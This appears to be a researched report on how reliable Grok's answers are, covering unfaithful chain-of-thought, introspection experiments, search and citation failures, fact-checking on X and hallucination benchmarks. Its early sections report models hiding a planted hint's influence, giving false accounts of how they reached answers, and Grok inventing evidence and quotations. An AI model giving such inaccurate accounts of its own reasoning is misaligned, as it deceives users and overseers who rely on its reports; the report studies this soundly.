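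Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one option, so they may have just kept their answers short.

Models also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" At least one of its arguments must be unsound. Models trained to reason before answering had fewer such failures, but still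 had some.

### The right sum and the wrong explanation

A model can give a valid method for reaching an answer without having used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

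Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. Carrying the one does prove that the answer is 95, so the explanation is useful to someone checking the sum, but it doesn't describe what the model did.

In harder cases, the explanation may not support the answer either. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. The researchers' method captures only part of a model's computation, so failing to find a calculation doesn't prove that none took place. They also needed hours to analyse prompts of a few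 dozen words, so the method is impractical for checking ordinary chats.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Models may still have some self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model introspects if it can report on its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing or less. Models have passed related tests on narrow tasks.

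In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model might be asked to name the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

On new tasks, Llama 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8%. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o's. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions partly followed, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

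The advantage disappeared on a question closer to this report's subject. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. Models also failed to predict features of longer answers, such as the tone of a film review they would write. Before the special training, they were poor at predicting their own behavior even on the simple tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which studied linguistic knowledge without such training, found no sign of introspection.

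Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-knowledge more directly by changing what was happening inside Claude. To isolate a concept such as "bread", he recorded the model's internal activity when a prompt mentioned bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference, v, to the model's internal state, h, while it was answering:

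new state = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. Claude was told in the prompt that researchers might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one. To succeed, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order mattered because Claude could otherwise have worked out the answer from its own words.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that Claude had detected an injection and identified the concept. Claude's descriptions of how the thought felt may have been confabulation.

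Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a chatbot why it said something. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal state before the word appeared, Claude tended to say the word was intentional. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state, as a truthful account of its reasons would have to. But the experiment also shows that an injected concept can make the account false.

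### What the replications found

Later studies have found that open models can also detect injected concepts, but are much worse at identifying them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts. At each model's best injection point, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of them and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither correctly named more than 14% at any injection point. When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. It seemed to detect that something was unusual and then guess what it was.

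Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama 50. A model that raises false alarms in 10% of such trials would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in 30. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, with only three false alarms in 972 trials of Gemma 3 27B. It also found that another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, detected 61% of injections but named the concept in just 3.3% of trials.

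Some detections of injected thoughts may come from a tendency to say yes. At one setting, an injection led Qwen3-235B to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so this tendency doesn't explain all the detections.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. The study added trials that left the model's internal state unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an answer option, they couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from a manipulated internal state. The models may therefore be detecting that something is odd without recognising that the cause is internal.

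Training strongly affects what models report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time before post-training, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at the strength tested. When the researchers suppressed its tendency to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of an injection inside models that denied noticing one. A chatbot's denial may therefore reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

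These experiments show more self-knowledge than the hint tests alone suggest, but it is of limited use to someone asking Grok to justify an answer, because noticing an artificial disturbance is much simpler than identifying which of many ordinary influences produced a reply.

### How people explain themselves

People also give false reasons in good faith. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and offer plausible explanations instead. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none volunteered its position as a reason. Turpin's models did much the same when an answer's position influenced their choice and they gave other reasons for it. Lederman and Mahowald also see a resemblance to people in models that notice an injection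 and then guess its content.

The comparison has limits. A shopper remembers choosing the stockings, even if they give the wrong reason, whereas Grok had no memory of its suspension and had to rely on whatever was in its context. The same explanation can also be accurate from a person but not from a model. Someone who learned addition at school and says they carried the one is probably right. Claude gave the same explanation because people often do, but it had reached the answer another way.

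The reasons a model gives are also easier to test than a person's, because researchers with access to the model can run it again from the same starting point without the suspected influence. They can't do this with a shopper who has already chosen from stockings laid out in a particular order.

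## What changes when the answer rests on retrieved sources?

Grok answers far more questions about recent events correctly when it can search, and readers can check its sources. In a test on English-language news in February 2026, Grok 4 got about 97% of multiple-choice questions right with web search and about 51% without it. But a search can return the wrong page, and a linked page may not support the sentence beside it. When the user asks for more, Grok may answer without using sources.

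### From question to citation

xAI's *Tools Overview* describes how Grok searches through the API. Grok identifies what information is needed, then either requests a tool or writes its final answer. If it requests a search, xAI's servers run it and return the results, and Grok again either requests a tool or answers. According to xAI's *Web Search*, Grok can also open web pages and extract information from them. When it has enough information, it writes the answer, and the API returns the URLs of the sources.

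To answer from retrieved sources, Grok has to decide to search, write a query, choose among the results, read them, write the answer and attach citations. When it answers from training, it only has to write the answer. If a retrieved page gives the date of an event, Grok will usually repeat that date, and the reader can open the page and look for it.

### Deciding whether to search

If Grok doesn't search, no later step can make up for it. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day for 14 days, they used an AI model to write 150 questions from that day's BBC News articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. They put the questions to six models, including Grok 4, each with its maker's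 search tool.

On 25 English questions each day, Grok averaged 0.8 errors with search and 12.2 without it, the largest increase of any model compared. Random guessing would produce 20 errors, so Grok could still answer some questions from what it already knew about the people and places in the news. It had to guess the rest because the questions had no "I don't know" option.

Grok's published system prompts largely leave the model to decide when to search. The Grok 4 prompt of July 2025, which Willison quotes, calls for a range of sources only on controversial questions that require a search, and Grok decides which ones do. The prompt also instructs Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

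Suzgun and colleagues quote a November 2025 version of Grok's prompt that encourages "deeper and wider searches" of X and includes the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff". That line is true only if Grok searches. The training data of the Grok 4 model in the BBC test ended in November 2024, and telling a model that its knowledge is current may make it less likely to search. Anthropic's prompt for Claude gives a cutoff date and directs users to web search for later events. Suzgun and colleagues caution that these differences in wording can't be shown to affect accuracy, because the models' training and search systems also differ.

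xAI told Grok not to search when answering questions about itself. After a search for Grok's surname turned up the "MechaHitler" meme, the company added a warning to the prompt that for such questions, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Willison (2025) also quotes the next instruction, "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases", to which xAI later added "even when asked". This kept the meme out of Grok's answers, but a model that follows the instruction must answer questions about its own recent conduct without looking for any record of it.

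### Writing the query and choosing a source

A badly chosen query can spoil an answer even if the search works. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 for a one-word opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, Grok searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which could return only Elon Musk's posts. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to require independent analysis.

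A reasonable query can also lead to the wrong source. Grok 4 answered 95.0% of all the BBC questions correctly, just behind Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. Three AI judges then sorted the six models' 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause of error | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant material, or too little | 38.8 |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7 |
| Gave the answer in the wrong form | 9.2 |
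| Replaced the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2 |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5 |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3 |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8 |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5 |

The judges all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so these shares are approximate, but failures to find the right source clearly outnumbered failures to understand it.

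Grok can cite reputable sources and still give a wrong answer. BBC Afrique had reported that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese captive who became a landowner in Florida, administered a land grant of about 2.02 hectares from 1813. Grok mentioned this grant, giving its size as five acres, but answered with a later grant of 350 acres, or about 141 hectares. It cited Wikipedia, the US National Park Service and the academic library JSTOR. A user who opened those links might find both grants without noticing that Grok had chosen the wrong one.

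The test also marked some defensible answers as wrong. The BBC reported that the TV drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok took each season's figures from Wikipedia, calculated a weighted average of 4.95 million and chose "five million". Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that a careful model could reasonably refine a rounded figure in this way.

All six models did worst in Hindi. Grok scored 86.0% in Hindi and at least 95.7% in every other language. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often gave different figures from the Hindi article. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

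Multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well these models do in ordinary conversation. On a single day in April 2026, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. Grok's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points without them. If the same drop applied to the main test, Grok would score about 82%. However, the judges counted replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, so some of the drop may come from such replies rather than from invented answers.

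### When the question is wrong

A search can also start from a mistake in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option that let the model reject the choices. One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., who had supposedly died at 84. In fact, his father, the civil rights leader, had died. GPT-5 accepted the premise and gave a birth name for the son, with two links that supported it.

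The table gives each model's accuracy on these altered questions and how often it pointed out or corrected the false premise.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | False premises detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 |

Grok scored 96% on the unaltered questions from the same days. It did best on the altered ones, but in at least 11 cases it chose the correct option without pointing out the mistake. In a conversation, a user could get an acceptable answer from Grok and keep believing the false premise.

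A follow-up question can contain a false premise from the chatbot's earlier answer. If Grok has named the wrong commander for a battle, a search for more about him may return a real biography of that person. The genuine source would then make the original mistake harder to notice.

### When the source is X

Grok can search X as well as the web. LangChain, a software library for building AI applications, lists four functions in its version of the X search tool: searching by keyword, searching by meaning, finding users and fetching whole threads. These give Grok access to eyewitness posts, official statements and rumours within minutes, often before any news outlet has published a report.

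A search by meaning ranks posts by how closely they resemble the query. An unofficial copy of Grok 4's instructions, published as *Grok 4*, limits each such search to ten posts. If a user asks whether a video is fake, posts calling it fake will probably match the query well, whether or not they are true, and might fill all ten results.

Ten posts that repeat a rumour are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports. Suppose each independent report is L times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. After n reports, Bayes' rule gives

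odds that the claim is true = odds before × Lⁿ

If the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 10 and each report doubles them (L = 2), ten independent reports raise the probability from 9% to 99%. If all ten posts copy the same report, they count as one, and the probability rises only to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but a model that treats copies as independent could become overconfident in any popular rumour. This mistake may have contributed to Grok's replies about Charlie Kirk.

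Grok's searches can also return its own earlier output, as happened with the "MechaHitler" meme. The same could happen with a factual error if users quote Grok's reply, others repeat it, and a later search returns those posts, which would seem to confirm the error.

In a public thread, earlier posts can influence Grok even without a search. In a statement quoted in *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, xAI blamed the @grok account's offensive replies in July 2025 on an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user. xAI said this led the account to prioritize earlier posts in the thread over responding responsibly. A thread full of people asserting a falsehood could affect a factual answer in the same way.

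### Whether the source supports the sentence

A model can find the right page and still miss the detail a user wants if it sees only part of that page. A search result may contain a title and a short extract, while the detail is in the tenth paragraph or a linked PDF. xAI's documentation describes Grok as browsing pages and extracting "relevant information", but doesn't specify how much of each page reaches the model. In HalluHard, the conversation test described earlier, models with web search often cited a real paper for a claim the paper didn't support, which suggests that the problem can be large.

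The BBC test results are more favourable, because models that found the right article almost always picked the right answer. But each of those questions required only a single fact. A long answer contains dozens of claims, and the model has to match each one to a passage that supports it.

In early 2025, Grok often failed even to link to a page that existed. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

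Grok 3, then in beta, answered 94% of the queries incorrectly, compared with 37% for Perplexity, the most accurate tool. In Grok 3's replies to 200 prompts, 154 citations led to error pages. Even when it identified the right article, it often made up the address. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage, which existed but didn't help a reader find the article. The researchers ran each query only once, and the task was unusual, so the results don't give an error rate for everyday questions.

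Grok has changed a lot since then, and a link the API takes directly from search results is much less likely to be invented. But Grok doesn't always provide one. In the BBC test, the researchers told every model to cite its sources, and 11.9% of Grok 4's 2,100 replies still had no link. Across the six models, those that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. Suzgun and colleagues counted the links and recorded where they led, but didn't check whether each page supported the claim beside it.

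Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that 30–50% of models' medical statements lacked adequate support even when the models gave sources. Current research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, may do better or worse.

DeepSearchQA tests questions that take several searches to answer. It compares each final answer with a reference answer, so a model can get full marks even if its citations don't support what it wrote. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 got 81.6% of the questions right, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor, Grok 4.5, and 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest score. xAI ran its own version of the test, using the software behind its coding agent.

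### Going deeper with and without the sources

One of the BBC questions was why NASA cut short the Artemis II mission's first launch rehearsal in February 2026. The answer was a hydrogen leak at the launch pad. Suppose a user asks Grok 4 this question. Grok searches, finds a NASA post and gives the correct answer with a link, and the user then types "go deeper".

If Grok searches again, or still has NASA's text in its context, it can add that the countdown stopped with five minutes and 15 seconds left and that the leak was in a connection that carries fuel into the rocket. The user can check both details in NASA's post.

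If Grok answers from its training, it has no information about the rehearsal beyond its own first reply. But it has probably learned about the hydrogen leaks that delayed Artemis I in 2022, so it might add a faulty seal or a repair from that mission. Those details would sound as credible as NASA's. The link from the first answer would still be on the screen, and the user might assume it supported the new details too.

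Grok could answer this way because it decides whether to search each time it receives a message. Unlike "Why did NASA stop the rehearsal?", which is plainly about a recent event, "go deeper" contains no date, name or other sign that anything needs looking up. The conversation also includes a confident answer to expand on, which may make Grok less likely to search again.

Grok may also no longer have the documents it used for its first answer. While Grok works on a reply, each new step includes the full conversation so far, according to xAI's *Tool Usage Details*. The software determines what remains for the next message. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a feature that compresses long conversations, partly to keep "stale tool output" from distracting the model. Tool output includes search results, so the compressed version may keep Grok's conclusion without the passage that supported it.

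Other settings preserve more. xAI's *Model Capabilities* says the API stores earlier prompts, reasoning and replies for 30 days by default so that a conversation can continue. Strands Agents, another library for developers, automatically keeps an encrypted record of Grok's searches between messages, so a user can ask Grok to list the addresses it used for an earlier answer. These documents are about the API, and the Grok apps may work differently.

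Keeping the sources doesn't solve the problem if they don't answer the user's next question. A short news report may give the cause of a leak and nothing about the repair, so a model asked about the repair must search again, report that it lacks the answer, or guess. A new search for each question can help, as it did for the small Qwen model in the *KnowMT-Bench* experiments.

Developers can check whether Grok searched again, because the API reports how many times Grok successfully used each tool. If the count for a follow-up is zero, any new details came from Grok's training or from text already in the conversation.

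## How often has Grok been right when asked to check a claim?

When X users asked Grok to check a post, its verdicts matched professional fact-checkers' about 58% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers matched each other. It has also identified many fake news pictures and videos as real. When Grok 4.7, the latest version, answered hard factual questions without web search, about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

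### Requests for fact-checks on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. An early version of the paper reported 1,671,841 requests, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version reported 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

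Most people who try Grok on X may ask it only one question. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) uses a random sample of 169,137 prompts and replies from March to May 2025, in which 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once and 1.46% did so five or more times. Taken at face value, at most 23% of users could have asked Grok a follow-up question in public. The real share would be lower, because some repeat users were asking about unrelated posts.

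But a sample makes repeat users look like one-time users. Mei and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in a single week that August, so a sample of 169,137 over twelve weeks was probably a small part of the traffic. If the sample caught 5% of all prompts, about 90% of the users who called on Grok five times and appeared in the sample would appear only once.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". Of the queried posts that were still online, only 15.5% were replies. Grok's own answers are replies, so most of these users were asking about an original post rather than something Grok had said. However, the search phrases would have missed follow-ups such as "tell me more" and "are you sure?". Public follow-ups are probably a minority of exchanges, but neither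 study counted them, and neither covers Grok's private chats, where follow-ups may be much more common.

Wack and Warren recovered Grok's answers about 24,439 posts. Grok judged 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1%. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. An AI model classified the answers. When the model and human coders both labeled a verdict true or false, they almost always agreed, but they agreed less often about which verdicts were mixed.

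### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

The early version of *@Grok Is This True?* was less favourable to Grok. Across 100 posts, agreement was 54.5% for Grok, 57.7% for Perplexity and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. The 9.5-point gap between Grok and the fact-checkers was statistically significant. It shrank to 1.4 points in the later version, partly because Grok's figure rose, but more because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less often on the larger set of posts. Other papers still quote the 54.5% figure.

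These changes don't show that Grok improved. Chance alone could easily move a figure like this by ten points in either direction with 100 posts, and by about seven with 188. The two versions may also describe slightly different products. The 54.5% was for the @grok account, and the early version found that Grok did better through the API, where it was not significantly worse than a fact-checker.

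The professionals disagreed with each other about four times in ten, so even an excellent fact-checker would score far below 100%. Grok's 58% agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that 42% of its verdicts were false. Many disagreements are also about degree. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had judged, and opposite verdicts, one true and one false, to only 13.6%. They differed less sharply on the remaining third.

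Wack and Warren found closer agreement in a simpler comparison, in which they asked a Perplexity model with web search whether the central claim of each post in a sample was accurate. The model's answers matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who investigated the claims, because two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

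All these comparisons score only Grok's verdict, not its explanation. If Grok correctly called a post false but invented a date or a quotation to support its answer, the answer would still count as correct.

Grok's verdicts can change what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a chatbot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. If readers trust Grok's wrong verdicts as much as its right ones, the wrong ones could change their beliefs just as much.

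### The Israel–Iran war

Mantzarlis (2026) concludes from this research in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against trusting it on fast-moving news and images of conflict. An early example of the problem came during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) used a monitoring service to collect Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June, the first days of the fighting. The service put the total at about 450,000. An AI model picked out nearly 130,000 that referred to the conflict, and almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

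The researchers then examined one AI-generated video, which purported to show the ruins of Tel Aviv's airport and had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before X displayed a correction on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% said it showed real damage at a different airport.

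Grok sometimes invented evidence, claiming that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It also contradicted itself, sometimes within a minute. If Grok had an independent 34% chance of accepting the video as real in each reply, two people asking would have got contradictory answers about 45% of the time. A user who asked again and got a different answer would therefore have learned very little from the change.

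The correction was a Community Note, a short comment that X users write and that X displays once enough raters with different views find it helpful. Grok began citing it within about a minute of the note's first known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the video, although a few replies still called the footage real. But Bobek and colleagues found that in 85.7% of cases where a post eventually received a helpful note, someone had already called on Grok before the note appeared.

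Grok may also be reducing the supply of notes. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok launched on X. Other changes on X could have contributed, but if people ask Grok instead of writing notes, Grok will have fewer corrections to draw on.

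DFRLab's 31% is not an error rate for Grok's coverage of the war, because the researchers sorted the 130,000 posts by subject and did not check them all for accuracy. The airport video was also a viral fake that had deceived many people. Grok did better on a false claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

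### Full Fact's trial

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has asked several chatbots about the claims it investigates. Just before publishing an article, a reporter writes a neutral question that a reader might ask and sends it to Grok 4, ChatGPT and three of Google's Gemini models through their APIs. After publication, Full Fact asks again to see whether the article has changed the answers.

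In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Many entries cover more than one model. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, ChatGPT in nine, and at least one of the three Gemini models in 21. Twenty of Grok's 23 errors concerned an image or a video. For example, it said that an AI-generated picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances burning was real, and that a fire near Glasgow Central Station was an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

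Grok's answers often improved after Full Fact published its articles. It corrected itself on the ambulances and several other claims, sometimes citing those articles. But it still accepted as real a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant and an AI-generated video of a protest about the cost of living.

Asked whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, Grok correctly said no. But it also invented a quotation in which Mamdani accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

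Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39. If every chatbot received the same questions, the gap between Grok and ChatGPT is still informative, because the total would be the same for both. But the comparison would cover only claims that Full Fact thought worth investigating, which are harder than most of what people ask.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that the API differs from the ordinary ChatGPT app, and that the prompts linked to social media posts without including the images or videos. This matters for Grok's results too, because a chatbot that couldn't open a link would have had to answer without seeing the picture, and models often describe pictures they haven't received. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest.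 X did not respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

### SpaceXAI's factuality test

Published hallucination rates for Grok range from under 1% to more than 60%. Most of this variation comes from differences in the test questions and in the denominators used to calculate the rates.

The lowest figures come from xAI's own factuality test, which measures how often a model makes unsupported or invented claims in a single response to a request for information. A separate grader compares the response with retrieved or known facts. xAI reports a rate of 1.7% for Grok 4.6, up from 0.98% for Grok 4.5, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok ran in xAI's coding agent software, and xAI presents the test alongside its search evaluations, so the model may have been able to look things up.

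xAI's description leaves open whether 1.7% is a share of responses or a share of claims, and the difference is large. If it is a share of responses, fewer than one answer in fifty contains an unsupported claim. If it is a share of claims and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 30 claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.017)³⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. The company has not published the questions, so outsiders can't judge how difficult they are either.

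### AA-Omniscience

The much higher rates come from a test of what models know without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 difficult questions in 42 subject areas, including law, health and software engineering. The company, which compares AI models from different developers, designed the test to penalise guessing. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The resulting index runs from −100 to 100.

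The test also has a hallucination rate, but this is not the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which includes partly correct answers and questions it declined. The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. To find the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, multiply the rate by the share it did not get right:

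wrong share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

According to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), accuracy rose from 35% for Grok 4.3 to 52% for Grok 4.5, while the hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%. The hallucination rate covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly, so Grok 4.5 answered about 26% of all questions wrongly (0.48 × 0.54), compared with about 16% for Grok 4.3 (0.65 × 0.25). Subtracting these shares from accuracy gives index scores of 26 for Grok 4.5 and 19 for Grok 4.3, which match the published scores of 26 and 18 apart from rounding.

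The table adds three other versions. Its last column gives the share of Grok's answers that were wrong, excluding questions it declined or answered only partly correctly.

| Model | Right (% of questions) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (% of questions) | Wrong (% of answers given) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 40 | 64 | about 38 | about 49 |
| Grok 4.20, second version | about 27 | 17 | about 12 | about 31 |
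| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 25 | 16 | 32 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 54 | 26 | 33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47 | 29 | 15 | 25 |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. Artificial Analysis gives rates of 22% for the first version of Grok 4.20 and 17% for the second. The second version's accuracy is inferred from Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026), which puts Grok 4.3 eight points ahead of it. The 64% rate for Grok 4 comes from Aigazine, which reported on charts circulating on X. Grok 4's accuracy is estimated from that rate and an index score only slightly above zero, meaning it gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Both results for Grok 4.7 come from *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026), which attributes them to Artificial Analysis.

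Grok 4 also got about half its answers wrong on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used.

The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 set a record for the lowest hallucination rate in March 2026 but trailed the leading models on overall ability. The record reflected how often it declined to answer. The second version gave a clearly right or wrong answer to only about 39% of the questions, and nearly a third of those answers were wrong.

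That proportion hardly changed over the next two models. Grok 4.3 attempted about 51% of the questions and Grok 4.5 about 78%, but each was wrong in about a third of its answers, so a user who received an answer had about the same reason to trust it from either model. Grok 4.5's hallucination rate was more than twice Grok 4.3's, however, and it was much more likely to guess when it lacked the answer.

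Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly have more knowledge but are also more confident in it. Grok 4.5 was three times the size of its predecessor. Grok 4.7 partly breaks this pattern. SpaceXAI says it is built on a larger base model than Grok 4.6, but the model guessed much less than Grok 4.5 and got slightly fewer questions right. Grok 4.7's results imply an index score of about 32. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the original version of the test, with 44.

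A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything it didn't know.

Newer scores aren't comparable with those in the table because, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models answer each of the new version's 3,000 questions once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on this version, at 4%.

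### After the first reply

None of these tests measures Grok's accuracy after a user asks it to elaborate. xAI's factuality test scores a single response, and AA-Omniscience allows one attempt at each question. Full Fact repeats its question, but only to see whether a newly published article changes the answer. DFRLab studied 312 replies to users asking about the same video, but did not separate first questions from follow-ups.

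Other tests of Grok also leave out requests for more detail. The Tow Center's citation test ran each query only once. In the second turn of the Grok 4.2 image test, the user disputed the answer instead of asking for more detail. Grok's contradictory replies about the Gaza photographs included real follow-ups, but journalists reported them because they were wrong, so they can't show how often Grok gets follow-ups wrong.

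The AA-Omniscience results may be the closest existing guide to Grok's accuracy when it expands on an answer without searching again. Requests for more detail tend to lead to obscure facts, and the test consists of hard questions that a model must answer from memory. Grok 4.7 was wrong in about a quarter of its answers. But each question stands alone and asks for one short answer. In a conversation, Grok would write a longer reply with its own earlier claims in the context, and either difference could make the error rate in conversation higher or lower.

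## How can confabulation under follow-up questions be measured?

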